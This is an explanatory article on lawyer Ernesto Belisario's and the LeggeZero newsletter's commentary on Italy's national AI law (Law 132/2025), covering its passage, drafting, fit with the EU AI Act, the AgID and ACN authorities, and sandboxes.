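# Ernesto Belisario's commentary on Italy's national AI law

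## Who Belisario is and what the law contains

Ernesto Belisario is an Italian lawyer who works on technology law and the digital side of public administration. He has followed Italy's national AI law from the government's approval of the first draft in April 2024, through its passage as Law 132/2025 in September 2025, to its slower implementation. Most of his commentary appeared in LeggeZero, a free weekly newsletter on AI, rules and rights that he writes with colleagues. The AI Act, an EU regulation, already binds every member state, so much of his commentary is about what a national law can usefully add.

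### The lawyer and the newsletter

Belisario has been a partner at the law firm E-Lex since October 2013, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. His practice there covers both technology law (electronic documents, e-invoicing, open data, privacy) and administrative law (transparency, procurement, the prevention of corruption). He advises companies, public administrations and the in-house companies that administrations own, so his writing on how public offices will cope with AI concerns the kind of client he advises. He also teaches and, according to the conference biography *Ernesto Belisario*, acts as data protection officer for public and private bodies, overseeing how they handle personal data. The Open Government Partnership, which brings governments and civil society together to make public administration more open, lists him as a member of its Italian team in its profile *Ernesto Belisario*.

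LeggeZero began in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its opening issue, LeggeZero's *AI* (2023), made the case for binding rules. Ethical charters had multiplied over five years, and most people agreed with their principles. LeggeZero thought legislators should decide what transparency or avoiding bias means in practice, rather than leaving it to companies' voluntary promises. The same issue warned against laws based on ideology or fear of the unfamiliar, and asked for rules that do not favour one technology or age too quickly. The later criticism of the Italian law therefore comes from people who wanted AI legislation.

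Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists eight authors for *Legge Zero*: Belisario, Stelio Pagnotta, Giovanni Maria Riccio, Francesca Ricciulli, Alessandro Greco, Adriana Peduto, Alessia Greco and Stefano Manca. Riccio, a university professor, co-founded E-Lex, and Peduto is a partner there. In his own entry, Belisario writes that he is a senior partner according to his business card but a nerd at heart.

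LeggeZero has eight authors and most of its analysis is unsigned, so an argument in it belongs to the newsletter as a group, even where it resembles something Belisario has said elsewhere. His personal views are those he signed or spoke under his own name. Both can appear on the same page, as in issue 33, *L'AI Act è stato pubblicato*, which includes the newsletter's collective guide to the EU regulation and a voice message from Belisario.

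### Two Senate hearings in April 2024

Belisario spoke to Senate committees twice in April 2024, but neither hearing was about the government's bill. On 3 April the Justice Committee heard him as part of its inquiry into AI in the courts. *Indagine conoscitiva sull'impatto dell'intelligenza artificiale nel settore della giustizia* (Senato della Repubblica, 2024) records his remarks word for word.

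Belisario opened with a photograph, telling the senators that an image-recognition system trained on tigers can mistake a dog for a tiger if the bars of a gate cast striped shadows on its coat. The mistake is funny on a photo-sharing site, but a similar one could count against an innocent person in a trial, where software might examine photographic evidence or match a case to precedents. He treated it as agreed that AI should support people and not replace them, and spent most of his time explaining why that principle is hard to keep. Judges must give reasons for their decisions, yet even the developers of some systems cannot explain a particular output. People also tend to trust a machine's output, as drivers trust a satellite navigator, and in the courts that habit could make decisions uniform and unresponsive to social change.

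He supported the AI Act, then close to final adoption, and wanted courts to assess the risk of each use of AI separately. A system that drafts the reasons for a judgment could sway the judge, whereas one that estimates a lawyer's odds of winning would not threaten anyone's rights and might reduce the number of lawsuits. He said that the justice system should put its records of past decisions into a common form before buying AI, and that contracts should require systems that judges and parties can understand. He also called for training and suggested soft law, such as guidelines, which authorities can revise more easily than statutes. Asked about deepfakes, he pointed out that labels on AI-generated content help only when its creators are willing to attach them.

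The second hearing, on 22 April, dealt with bill 1066, which Lorenzo Basso and three other senators from the opposition Democratic Party had introduced in March. The Senato della Repubblica's *Norme per lo sviluppo e l'adozione di tecnologie di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) contains the bill and the committee's records. The bill proposed €300 million a year from 2024 to 2028 for AI development and €400 million a year from 2024 to 2026 for training workers. It also provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's guidance, and required labels on AI-generated content.

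Belisario and the other speakers, including the head of the news agency ANSA and the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, spoke by video link. The official record of the session lists the speakers but does not report what they said. The closest to an account is Basso's statement to the committee the next day that the speakers had been broadly favourable, above all on training. This is a sponsor's summary of several people's evidence, so it does not establish what Belisario himself requested. However, Belisario had asked the Justice Committee for training, among other things, less than three weeks earlier.

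### What the AI Act leaves to Italy

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly, so companies and public bodies must follow it even if no national law repeats its rules. It grades uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as some used by employers or courts, and requires disclosure in cases such as chatbots and deepfakes. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that many different products are built on.

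Each member state must still name at least one notifying authority, which accredits and monitors the organisations that check whether AI systems conform to the Act, and at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects systems on the market and can impose penalties. LeggeZero's *Ecco cosa conterrà la legge italiana sull'IA* (2025), issue 80, noted that the deadline for naming them was the start of August 2025 and that Italy had put its choice in the national bill. States must also set the scale of penalties within the Act's limits and provide for a sandbox.

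The Act also leaves some matters outside its scope. Andrea Bertolini, in *Audizione al Parlamento del 6 Maggio 2025*, told Italian deputies that the regulation mainly concerns product safety, and that national law applies once a product has its certificate. By his account, an Italian statute therefore had substantive matters to regulate.

### From cabinet to statute

Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio proposed the AI law, and the cabinet chose to introduce it as an ordinary bill rather than a decree-law. The Italian government can issue a decree-law when it needs to act quickly. A decree-law takes effect immediately but lapses unless parliament converts it into law within sixty days. An ordinary bill has no force until both houses approve the same text. The Chamber of Deputies amended the version the Senate had passed, so the bill had to return to the Senate for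 a third vote.

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The cabinet approves the bill | |
| 20 May 2024 | The government presents it to the Senate as no. 1146 | |
| 20 March 2025 | The Senate passes an amended text | 85 to 42 |
| 25 June 2025 | The Chamber passes it, with changes, as no. 2316 | 136 to 94, 5 abstentions |
| 17 September 2025 | The Senate passes the Chamber's version | 77 to 55, 2 abstentions |
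| 23 September 2025 | The President signs it as Law 132/2025 | |
| 10 October 2025 | The law enters into force | |

Parliament changed the bill less than its long passage might suggest. LeggeZero's *Cosa prevede il disegno di legge sull'IA approvato dal Senato* (2025), issue 66, reports that the Senate's text had two more articles than the original and that LeggeZero's analysis from a year earlier was still valid. In the most visible reversal, the Senate added a duty to install AI systems for public use on servers in Italy, and the Chamber removed it after critics warned that it would cut administrations off from common services hosted abroad. Under a milder provision that remains, public procurement platforms may favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres. The Chamber also added a coordinating committee, chaired by the prime minister or a delegate, to steer public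 bodies that work on digital innovation and AI.

LeggeZero's account of the changes is not always exact. Issue 80 presented the rule that children under 14 need parental consent to use AI as something the Chamber had introduced. But LeggeZero had quoted almost the same rule from the government's draft in April 2024, when it asked whether a child would need permission to talk to Siri or Alexa, and it seemed that they would.

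### Twenty-eight articles

The law has six chapters. Articles 1 to 6 set out general principles. Articles 7 to 18, the longest chapter, cover specific fields, including health care, work, the professions, public administration, the courts and cybersecurity. Articles 19 to 24 cover the national AI strategy, the authorities, support for investment and several delegations. In a delegation, parliament sets criteria and the government writes detailed rules in legislative decrees, which have the force of law. The last three chapters are short and cover users and copyright (Article 25), criminal law (Article 26), and financial and final provisions (Articles 27 and 28). Copyright protects work made with AI tools only if it results from the author's own intellectual effort, and a new offence punishes harmful and deceptive deepfakes with one to five years in prison. Schools and transport have no article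 of their own, a gap that LeggeZero pointed out in March and June 2025.

Under most of the sector rules, AI may assist but a person decides. In health care, according to the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), Italy's official journal, AI systems support prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but doctors always make the decision, and patients have a right to know that AI is in use. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only in a supporting role and must tell their clients that they use it.

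The article on the courts bears most directly on what Belisario had told senators. The government's draft allowed judges to use AI only to organise and simplify their work and to search case law and legal writing. During the Senate's examination, the bill's rapporteurs proposed a text without that limit. On 19 March 2025 the Justice Committee asked for the original wording to be restored, in an opinion printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), but the Senate passed the bill the next day without restoring it. The law reserves to the judge every decision on the interpretation of the law, on facts and evidence, and on the ruling itself. In LeggeZero's view, though, the change implicitly lets AI draft judgments and examine the parties' written arguments. Belisario had given the Justice Committee the example of AI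 drafting the reasons for a judgment as a risky use. He worried that a ready-made draft would influence the judge, and the article gives no protection against that.

### The government's case and LeggeZero's first answer

The government's main argument was that the bill accompanies the AI Act in areas that belong to domestic law and does not duplicate it. It made this argument in its technical analysis, which the Senate's Constitutional Affairs Committee reported in a July 2024 opinion. Research staff at the Camera dei deputati, the lower house, similarly wrote in a dossier that the bill aimed to set governance principles and specific measures suited to Italy, both to limit risks and to take up opportunities. A senator who spoke for the bill said one of its general objectives was to make Italy more competitive.

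The law's opening articles set out the other half of the case, that human beings stay at the centre. Article 1 promotes a correct, transparent and responsible use of AI "in an anthropocentric dimension", and article 3 requires respect for human autonomy and decision-making, with human oversight and the possibility of intervention. This is consistent with what Belisario had said in the Senate, where he treated the principle as agreed and putting it into practice as the difficulty. Ministers also said that Italy was the first EU country with a comprehensive national law on AI.

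LeggeZero had already rejected an earlier and broader version of that claim, that Italy would be the first country with rules on AI. It did so in issue 22, *Il DDL del Governo su IA, spiegato bene*, published in April 2024 before the government had officially released the text. The bill was still months from becoming law, and other countries had already acted. Spain had approved the legislation setting up its AI agency, AESIA, in 2021, and Germany had changed its road traffic code that year to allow self-driving vehicles. LeggeZero did welcome the decision to proceed by ordinary bill instead of decree-law, since parliament could then discuss and amend the proposal, and hoped for the widest possible debate inside and outside parliament.

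Those examples are enough to refute the broad claim. They are weaker evidence against the narrower one, because the Spanish measure created an institution, the German one regulated a single kind of product, and neither is a general law on AI. LeggeZero also argued that being first has no value in itself, and that what matters is having clear rules that make innovation possible while protecting people's rights and the stability of democracy. It already had doubts by that standard in April 2024, about principles that the AI Act states more strictly, the number of decrees still to come, and a clause that ruled out new public spending.

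## How the law is drafted and how it fits with the EU AI Act

The cabinet approved the AI bill in April 2024, about a month before the EU finished adopting the AI Act, so the Italian text had to fit a regulation that was not yet in force. LeggeZero criticizes the drafting for what it repeated from the Act and what it left for later.

### Definitions

Article 2 of the draft gave Italian definitions of an AI system, an AI model and data. LeggeZero wrote in April 2024 that it was probably better legally to refer to the definitions already in the AI Act and Italy's Digital Administration Code, since a second set could duplicate the first or diverge from it. In July, the Senate's Constitutional Affairs Committee made the narrower recommendation that the definition of AI models be aligned with the Act's, in an opinion the Senate later printed with the bill. Camilla Burelli, a scholar of EU law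 at the University of Milan, explained in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* (2025) that the draft's definition of models was broad enough to include general-purpose models, which the Act defines separately. A developer therefore could not be sure that an Italian rule on "models" covered the same products as the European one.

The Senate accepted the advice. Article 1(2) now requires everyone to interpret and apply the law in conformity with the AI Act, where the draft had mentioned only EU law in general. According to the rapporteurs' draft amendments, which the software industry association AssoSoftware (2025) published, the reason for the change was that the Act came out after the cabinet had approved the bill. Article 2 now takes its definitions of AI systems and AI models from the Act, but the text in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia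 di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) still has its own definition of "data". LeggeZero therefore slightly overstated the change when it reported in March 2025 that the Senate had removed the bill's own definitions.

Some EU lawyers think that even referring to the AI Act is a mistake. Article 2 also refers to the Act for anything the Italian law does not expressly cover. Giulia Agrati, a researcher at the same university, objects in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (2025) that an EU regulation applies directly and needs no national law to invoke it. A reader of article 2 might conclude that the Act matters only where Italian law does not cover something. Article 1(2) should prevent that reading in court, but Agrati worries about civil servants. They will be the first to apply both texts, will probably start with the Italian one, and cannot ask the EU's judges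 for guidance. She would have deleted article 2 altogether, which goes further than LeggeZero's advice.

### The European Commission's opinion

Under Directive (EU) 2015/1535, member states must send draft technical rules to the European Commission before adopting them, and the Commission can object by issuing a "detailed opinion". Italy sent the bill on 2 August 2024, and the Commission replied on 4 or 5 November (sources differ). A state that ignores a detailed opinion risks infringement proceedings.

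Accounts of what the opinion covered also differ. Burelli, who worked from a record of the Chamber of Deputies, writes that it concerned article 5(1)(d), on data centres, and article 23, on labels for AI-generated content. She adds that the Commission did not challenge the definition of AI models, because a definition is not formally a technical rule. *AI Legislation*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists eight subjects, including that definition. Most likely, the Commission formally objected to the two provisions Burelli names and added recommendations on the other subjects. The abstract of a law article, *Sugli inviti rivolti dalla Commissione europea all'Italia*, supports this, since it describes the remarks on health care, the professions and the courts as "invitations" to amend the bill.

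| Subject | The Commission's request, according to Hogan Lovells | Parliament's response |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the AI Act | Name the Act and use its definitions | Did so in articles 1 and 2, but kept a definition of "data" |
| Data centres | Limit "critical data" to national security | Changed the term to "strategic data" and made the preference for Italian centres optional |
| Health care | Require only that patients know AI is in use | Dropped the duty to explain the benefits and the system's decision logic |
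| Professions | Remove limits on systems that are not high-risk | Softened the wording, but kept AI in a supporting role |
| Courts | Allow AI if it does not harm fundamental rights | Removed the list of permitted uses and reserved decisions to the judge |
| Labels on AI content | Avoid overlap with the Act | Deleted article 23 |
| Authorities | Ensure their independence | Kept AgID and ACN |
| Penalties | Align the delegation with the Act's own penalties | Kept a delegation that covers penalties |

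Agrati considers the deletion of article 23 the Senate's most important change. The article would have required broadcasters to show a visible mark with the letters "IA" at the start and end of AI-generated material. The AI Act already requires providers to make such material detectable and users to disclose deepfakes, but it does not prescribe such a mark. LeggeZero missed this overlap in April 2024, when it described the labels and expected parliament to extend the platforms' duties from video to audio. In March 2025 it left the deletion out of its list of the Senate's main changes and summed up the opinion, which it had reported on in issue 53, as a request for better coordination with the AI Act.

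The provision on data centres changed less. The government's draft (Governo italiano, 2024) directed public procurement platforms to favour suppliers that keep critical data in Italy, while the Senate's version only allows them to do so. Agrati thinks this still invites officials to discriminate by nationality, which EU rules on free movement forbid. Burelli mentions parliamentary amendments that would have extended the preference to data centres in any member state. These would have removed most of the problem, but parliament did not adopt them.

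Opinions differed on whether these changes settled the matter. In May 2025, Fernanda Faini, who teaches legal informatics, told deputies that the Senate had only partly resolved the Commission's concerns (*Osservazioni e proposte*, 2025). In July, the Senate's EU Policies Committee noted that the Senate had accepted some of its earlier remarks, and it found no conflict with EU law in the Chamber's amendments. Its opinion appears in the Senato della Repubblica's report of the same title for the final vote. Agrati, writing days after that opinion, still thought infringement proceedings were possible.

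There is also a case that the Commission asked for too much. *Sugli inviti* distinguishes running an AI system from using its output, and argues that the EU has no general power to legislate on the use of output. On that view, Italy would decide what a doctor, lawyer or judge may do with an AI-generated text. This argument is a more precise version of the government's claim that the bill accompanies the Act in areas of domestic law. If the argument is right, EU law did not require the Senate to drop the limit on judges' use of AI.

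### Article 3(5) and the rules on training data

The Senate also added article 3(5), under which the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. Anitec-Assinform, the association of Italy's digital technology companies, welcomed the addition because it feared that stricter national rules would slow the adoption of AI.

LeggeZero saw a potential contradiction because the same text delegates to the government the power to set rules on data, algorithms and mathematical methods for training AI systems, and those rules could well contain new obligations. LeggeZero cites the delegation as article 14-bis, a number that appears to come from an amendment placed after the draft's article 14, on the courts. A new article on personal data was then added, so the article on the courts became article 15 and the delegation became article 16, its number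 in the enacted law.

The two provisions can coexist if the decrees on training deal with matters outside the AI Act, such as compensation for someone whose data a developer has misused. They would conflict if a decree set stricter training requirements than the Act for the same systems. Article 3(5) refers to what "the present law" produces, so a government might argue that it does not restrict a later decree. EU law would still restrict the decree because, as Faini reminded the deputies, a regulation prevails over conflicting national rules. LeggeZero therefore identified a risk in how the government uses the delegation rather than an inconsistency in the law as it stands.

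Faini saw the same risk in article 24, the broader delegation for adapting Italian law to the AI Act and regulating unlawful uses of AI. She asked parliament to confine the government to points that the Act omits or leaves to member states. The trade union confederation CGIL, in *Audizione presso le Commissioni riunite IX e X* (2025), also objected to such an extensive delegation.

A hearing paper published by the Camera dei deputati (2025) makes the opposite criticism of article 3(5), that its wording could suggest that only EU law governs AI. That would be wrong, because the Italian law itself creates a new duty for lawyers and accountants to tell clients that they use AI. Article 3(5) is accurate only if it refers to requirements for AI systems and models, not to the conduct of the people who use them.

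### General principles and gaps

LeggeZero agreed with the principles in the bill's opening articles, such as transparency, respect for fundamental rights and human decision-making. But it doubted that such general statements were useful in a statute when the AI Act protects the same things more specifically and strictly. It also saw many of the sector rules as mere statements of principle.

In June 2025 LeggeZero warned that AI legislation around the world risked producing "norme manifesto", laws that add little to familiar and sometimes vague ethical principles. It did not explicitly apply the label to Italy, but it made a similar criticism of the Chamber's amendments to the Italian bill. One new clause protects democratic debate from unlawful interference through AI, and another promotes AI among small and medium-sized firms. LeggeZero supported both aims but found no concrete means of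 achieving them. Agrati similarly writes that the bill mostly sets out principles, many of them closely modelled on the Act, and lacks the technical and operational instructions one would expect in a law meant to apply an EU regulation.

This criticism fits the opening articles better than the rest of the law. The deepfake offence carries a prison sentence, and professionals' duty to inform their clients applies without a further decree. When the Senate passed the law, the under-secretary Alberto Barachini told the news agency AGI (2025) that it works alongside the AI Act and adds safeguards, such as the deepfake offence. That is a good example, because the Act requires disclosure of deepfakes but does not make harmful ones a crime. LeggeZero asked legislators in 2023 to decide what transparency means in practice, and Article 3 is harder to defend by that standard.

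LeggeZero's remark that schools and transport are missing is weaker, because the AI Act applies across sectors and so still covers them. Agrati even thinks that sector-by-sector rules clash with the Act's general design, so on her view a chapter on schools would have made matters worse. The remark also fits badly with LeggeZero's preference for a short law. It would be stronger if LeggeZero had named a problem in schools or transport that the Act leaves open.

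The parental-consent rule for children under 14, which had prompted LeggeZero's question about Siri and Alexa, has a clearer drafting problem. It covers access to "AI technologies", whereas article 2 defines AI systems and AI models, so the definitions do not settle its scope. In November 2024 the Senate's Justice Committee suggested clearer consent requirements that would take account of the AI Act's risk classes and the purpose of each use. The version LeggeZero described in June 2025 still did not distinguish uses by risk or purpose. LeggeZero, by then focused on enforcement, called the rule interesting and hoped that age checks would work better than they had on social networks.

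### How many implementing acts?

Many provisions need further measures before they take full effect. LeggeZero counted seven regulations and decrees in April 2024, and "at least six" in both March and June 2025. When the law entered into force, Belisario said that its full implementation depended on twelve decrees and implementing measures (Pierluigi Sandonnini, 2025, *Entra in vigore la legge 132/2025*).

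The counts refer to different versions of the text, and "at least six" is a minimum, so they do not show that parliament nearly doubled the work. Belisario's category is also broader, since "measures" can include guidelines and other acts that are neither regulations nor decrees. Neither he nor LeggeZero listed the items, so the counts cannot be reconciled exactly. The Senate added at least one item, the delegation on training data, so the fall from seven to "at least six" is hard to explain except as a different way of counting. The measures named in the sources include legislative decrees on the AI Act, on unlawful uses and on training data, a ministerial decree on AI in health care, and rules from the Justice Ministry on AI in the courts.

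Much depends on the decrees, and this matters more than their exact number. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) said in September that an overall judgement of the law would have to wait for them. Belisario told Sandonnini that even a good law can be worse than none if it remains unimplemented and creates formal obligations without giving people the means to meet them. LeggeZero had raised the concern in March that Italian firms and administrations would wait for rules that seldom arrive on time, while competitors abroad moved ahead without such constraints.

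Some delegation was unavoidable. The AI Act requires member states to set penalties, and the government's draft included a delegation for adapting Italian law to the Act. Agrati points out that much of the Act's detail depends on measures the Commission had not yet adopted in July 2025, so a national law that settled everything at once could have been out of date from the start. Leaving detail to later decrees reduces that risk. This argument supports the delegation on adapting to the Act more strongly than the one on unlawful uses, where Faini thought the government's discretion was too wide.

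### Essential rules and soft law

LeggeZero proposed instead that the statute contain only the strictly necessary rules during the first phase of the AI Act, and that the competent authorities cover the rest through soft law. Belisario had suggested something similar for the courts in his evidence to the Justice Committee.

LeggeZero's evidence gives this proposal little support. To show that implementing measures arrive late, it cited AgID's blockchain guidelines, which were due from 2018 and which, it said, AgID had never adopted. But guidelines are soft law. If AgID could not produce them in seven years, replacing decrees with guidelines would not by itself make the rules arrive sooner. The delay may come from the staff, money or priorities of the body responsible, which a different type of document would not change. LeggeZero also warned in June 2025 against compliance systems that depend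 on hundreds of pages of implementing guidelines, and a short statute with plenty of soft law could produce such a system.

A better defence of the proposal is that late guidelines do less harm if the statute works without them. A clear duty to tell patients about AI applies from the first day, and guidance can later explain how to carry it out. If parliament instead delegates the rule to the government, there may be no rule until the government acts. This argument supports the first half of LeggeZero's proposal, for a few precise and directly usable rules, more than the second. Soft law is also limited, because an authority cannot create a criminal offence by issuing guidelines and parliament does not vote on them.

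### Too slow or too early?

LeggeZero also criticised the pace of the legislation. The Senate took eleven months over its first reading and, in LeggeZero's view, made no significant changes. By June 2025 the bill had been under way for fourteen months, which LeggeZero called normal for Italy but inadequate for AI. It compared this pace with ChatGPT's growth over the same period, from 180 million monthly users to 800 million weekly users. These figures understate the growth, because fewer people use a service every week than every month. LeggeZero also wrote that the number of large language models had risen from 12 to 35, but did not explain which models it counted.

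Yet LeggeZero had also called for the widest possible debate on the bill, which takes time. In June 2025 it wrote that legislators must combine democratic deliberation with the speed of technology, and that nobody had a definitive recipe for doing so. It ended by asking whether lawmaking needed techniques as innovative as AI, but did not propose any.

The two positions are compatible if the complaint is that the Senate used the time badly. But for part of the eleven months, a final vote was impossible because EU rules required Italy to postpone adoption while the Commission examined the bill, until about December 2024 by Burelli's estimate. Committee work could continue, and it did. The changes that followed were also more significant than LeggeZero acknowledged, since they removed the labelling article and most of the separate definitions. A much faster law would have kept some of the overlap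 with the AI Act that LeggeZero had warned about.

Faini and Agrati made the opposite criticism, that Italy was legislating too early. Faini argued that a national law would make more sense once the AI Act applied in full and its gaps were visible. But the Act required Italy to choose its authorities by August 2025, so waiting would have made that choice too late, and parliament missed the deadline anyway. The argument for waiting is stronger for the sector rules, which had no such deadline.

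## AgID and ACN as the national authorities

Article 20 of Law 132/2025 named Italy's national authorities about two months after the EU deadline. AgID, the agency for digital public services, became the notifying authority, and ACN, the cybersecurity agency, became the market surveillance authority. The government had proposed both in April 2024, and neither house of parliament changed the choice. Critics objected mostly that the two agencies answer to the government. LeggeZero reported that objection but raised a different one, that a single AI project may have to deal with too many authorities.

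### What each agency does

Article 20 assigns the roles briefly. The detailed powers come from a legislative decree, which the cabinet approved in draft in June 2026 and sent to parliament as Government Act 421. The Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) contains the government's article-by-article explanation of the draft.

AgID mainly supervises the organisations that certify AI systems, rather than the systems themselves. Before some high-risk systems can go on sale, an outside body must check that they meet the AI Act's requirements. AgID assesses the organisations that want to do this work, designates those that qualify, and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. It then audits them and, after hearing their side, can limit, suspend or withdraw a designation. It can also fine a body that lacks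 independence or carries out its checks badly. AgID is also responsible, under article 20, for promoting innovation in AI.

ACN deals with AI systems that are already on the market or in use. It can open a case after a serious incident, a complaint that is not clearly unfounded, a report from another authority, or a check of its own. It can demand information, inspect and impose fines. For a minor violation, it can instead order the company to stop. If the company ignores the order, it risks a fine up to a third higher than the one for the original violation. When companies test high-risk systems in real conditions, ACN can inspect without warning. As the single contact point with the EU, it also reports to the Commission each year on the fines imposed by all the Italian authorities.

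The AI Act sets conditions for both roles. Under article 28, a notifying authority must have no conflict of interest with the certifiers it assesses, and the officials who assess a certifier cannot also decide on its designation. The authority may not do the certifiers' work or sell consultancy. Article 70 requires all national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". They also need enough money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. A country may give both roles to one body and does not have to create a new one.

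### Why the government chose existing agencies

The government explained its choice of AgID and ACN in an impact analysis that the Italian Senate printed in May 2024. The government said that existing agencies had the necessary expertise, especially in a specialised field such as cybersecurity, and that the choice was proportionate to what the AI Act requires. It also expected the bill to designate the authorities before the EU deadline.

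Speed was a good reason to avoid creating a new authority. In March 2025, by LeggeZero's count, Italy was one of only six member states that had not formally chosen their authorities, and a new body would have had to recruit all its staff.

The government's argument from expertise applies to only part of the job. A cybersecurity agency knows how to test whether someone can hack an AI system, but testing whether a recruitment system discriminates against women takes different skills. The government also weakened its argument for AgID in 2026, when it acknowledged in its report on the draft decree that the agency was persistently short of staff.

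### Do the agencies answer to the government?

The prime minister appoints the directors of both agencies, but parliament elects the members of the Garante, the data protection authority. The difference matters most when the government uses AI, because ACN might have to investigate a ministry while answering to the head of the same government.

LeggeZero reports that the Commission, the opposition parties and civil society organisations all contested the agencies' independence. The Rete diritti umani digitali, a network that includes Amnesty International, Privacy Network and The Good Lobby Italia, ran the civil society campaign. After the Senate's vote in March 2025, the network promised to continue its campaign because senators had rejected amendments on the choice of authorities and on biometric surveillance.

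LeggeZero did not itself raise the independence objection in the issues that discuss the bill most fully. It had covered the likely choice of AgID and ACN since issue 18. Issue 22 described what each agency would do and added that the Garante would keep its powers, as it had to, but raised no objection about independence. Issue 66 reports the critics' view and cites issues 22 and 49 for background. Issue 80 observed that the Chamber had kept both agencies despite requests to reconsider, and counted governance among the bill's unresolved problems, but the problem it described was complexity. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the independence objection to LeggeZero or Belisario.

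The government answered by calling AgID and ACN "two independent authorities" in its impact analysis. That is generous, because in Italy the term usually refers to bodies outside the government, such as the Garante or the communications regulator AGCOM. The government could have made a better argument, that article 70 is about how authorities use their powers and does not say who must appoint their directors. A new agency would not necessarily have been more independent either. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, belongs to a ministry.

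The draft decree gave critics more specific grounds. ACN would propose the regulation on how it carries out inspections, but the prime minister would adopt it. A committee in the prime minister's office, separate from the one that steers the national AI strategy, could set a common approach for the authorities' guidelines and for their agreements with each other. Both powers cover general rules. The government's report mentions no power that would let a minister decide an individual case, but a rule about when ACN may inspect public bodies could matter more than any single decision.

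The draft also assigned some of the most sensitive cases to the Garante instead of ACN. The Garante would be the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and democratic processes, as article 74(8) of the AI Act provides. ACN would still supervise other high-risk systems that the state uses, such as those that assess eligibility for welfare benefits. The objection is therefore weaker for police facial recognition than for AI in the ordinary work of ministries.

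The Garante itself did not contest the choice of agencies when it reviewed the draft. In its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), it found the text consistent overall with the AI Act and asked for changes that mostly concerned its own powers.

### How many authorities for one project?

Article 20 leaves the powers of the Garante and AGCOM unchanged. In issue 80, LeggeZero concluded that a company developing or using a single AI system might have to deal with AgID, ACN, the Garante and AGCOM, which it called "not exactly a simplification".

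Few projects would involve all four authorities. AGCOM matters mainly for online platforms, because it coordinates enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act in Italy. AgID matters if the system needs an outside certifier or takes part in a sandbox. An Italian social network that tested a new AI system in the national sandbox, using its members' personal data, could well have to deal with all four. Some firms would have to deal with authorities that are not on LeggeZero's list.

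LeggeZero's own example from March 2025, a bank that uses AI for credit scoring, belongs to this last group. The Senate had just given roles to three financial regulators: the Bank of Italy, CONSOB, which supervises securities markets, and IVASS, which supervises insurance. LeggeZero explained that the Bank of Italy would therefore supervise the bank's system. This is correct, because the AI Act classes the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and the draft decree assigns that category to the Bank of Italy. Several other bodies could still be involved:

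| Body | Role in the credit-scoring case |
|---|---|
| Bank of Italy | Checks that the bank follows the AI Act, with powers to inspect and fine it |
| ACN | Probably supervises the software company, if the bank bought the system from one |
| Garante | Enforces data protection law, including the limits on fully automated decisions |
| Arbitro Bancario Finanziario | Hears customers' disputes with the bank outside court |
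| AgID | Has a role only if the system goes through the sandbox |
| AGCOM | Has no obvious role |

Under the draft, the financial regulators can use their new powers only against financial institutions. A software company is not normally one, so ACN, as the general authority, would be responsible for it. One faulty system could then lead to two investigations, with the Bank of Italy examining how a bank used it and ACN examining how its supplier built it.

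AgID is absent because the AI Act lets developers of credit-scoring systems check conformity themselves, without an outside certifier. The bank would therefore deal with at least two authorities, the Bank of Italy and the Garante, and only the Garante is among LeggeZero's four.

Under the draft, the financial regulators supervise only two high-risk uses of AI, credit scoring and the assessment of risk and prices in life and health insurance. IVASS supervises the insurance use, which for now leaves CONSOB without a category of its own. LeggeZero described the regulators' role too broadly, as covering AI used to provide services in their sectors. If a bank used AI to detect fraud, which the AI Act excludes from the credit-scoring category, ACN would supervise that system and would be expected to work with the financial regulators.

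Italy chose little of this overlap. EU law already provides for separate data protection authorities and digital services coordinators, and the AI Act normally assigns oversight of these high-risk financial uses to existing financial supervisors. Italy could have combined the roles of AgID and ACN in one agency, but that would not have helped the bank, which would rarely deal with AgID.

Italy had more freedom over coordination, and LeggeZero's complaint is stronger here. The draft relies largely on agreements that the authorities still have to make among themselves. For products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, ACN and the relevant product authority would carry out joint checks. If they disagreed about who was responsible, the Ministry of Enterprises would call a meeting to settle it. These arrangements may keep the authorities from contradicting one another,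 but the bank in the example would still have no single office to approach.

### Sandboxes

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to be running a regulatory sandbox for supervised testing by August 2026. In April 2024, LeggeZero expressed surprise that the Italian bill did not mention one. It said an early start would help companies and public bodies find their way through the new rules.

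LeggeZero was commenting on an unofficial draft, however. A month later the government wrote in its impact analysis that AgID and ACN would set up and jointly run sandboxes, a task now in article 20(1)(c) of the law. In March 2025 LeggeZero complained more precisely that the bill had no general rule on how sandboxes would be created and run, which it called a significant gap. This criticism was fair, because article 20(1)(c) gives the two agencies the job but does not settle who can apply, how the agencies choose between applicants or what happens to the results.

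The draft decree went much further, with six articles on the subject. It created a national sandbox under AgID and ACN and gave priority to start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. A working group with equal numbers of members from each agency would screen applications, select projects and monitor the tests. The committee in the prime minister's office would set the strategy and the order in which companies enter. The authorities would report every year to the EU's AI Office and to the prime minister's office, which could use the results to revise the rules. Regions could have their own sandboxes. A bank could test a credit-scoring system either in the national sandbox or in the existing one for financial technology.

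On paper, this addresses most of LeggeZero's complaint. But the directors of AgID and ACN must still issue joint decrees on access, selection criteria and the working group, and the prime minister must issue another on coordination with the financial sandbox. A company could not apply under the draft alone, so the delay LeggeZero warned implementing acts could cause could easily recur.

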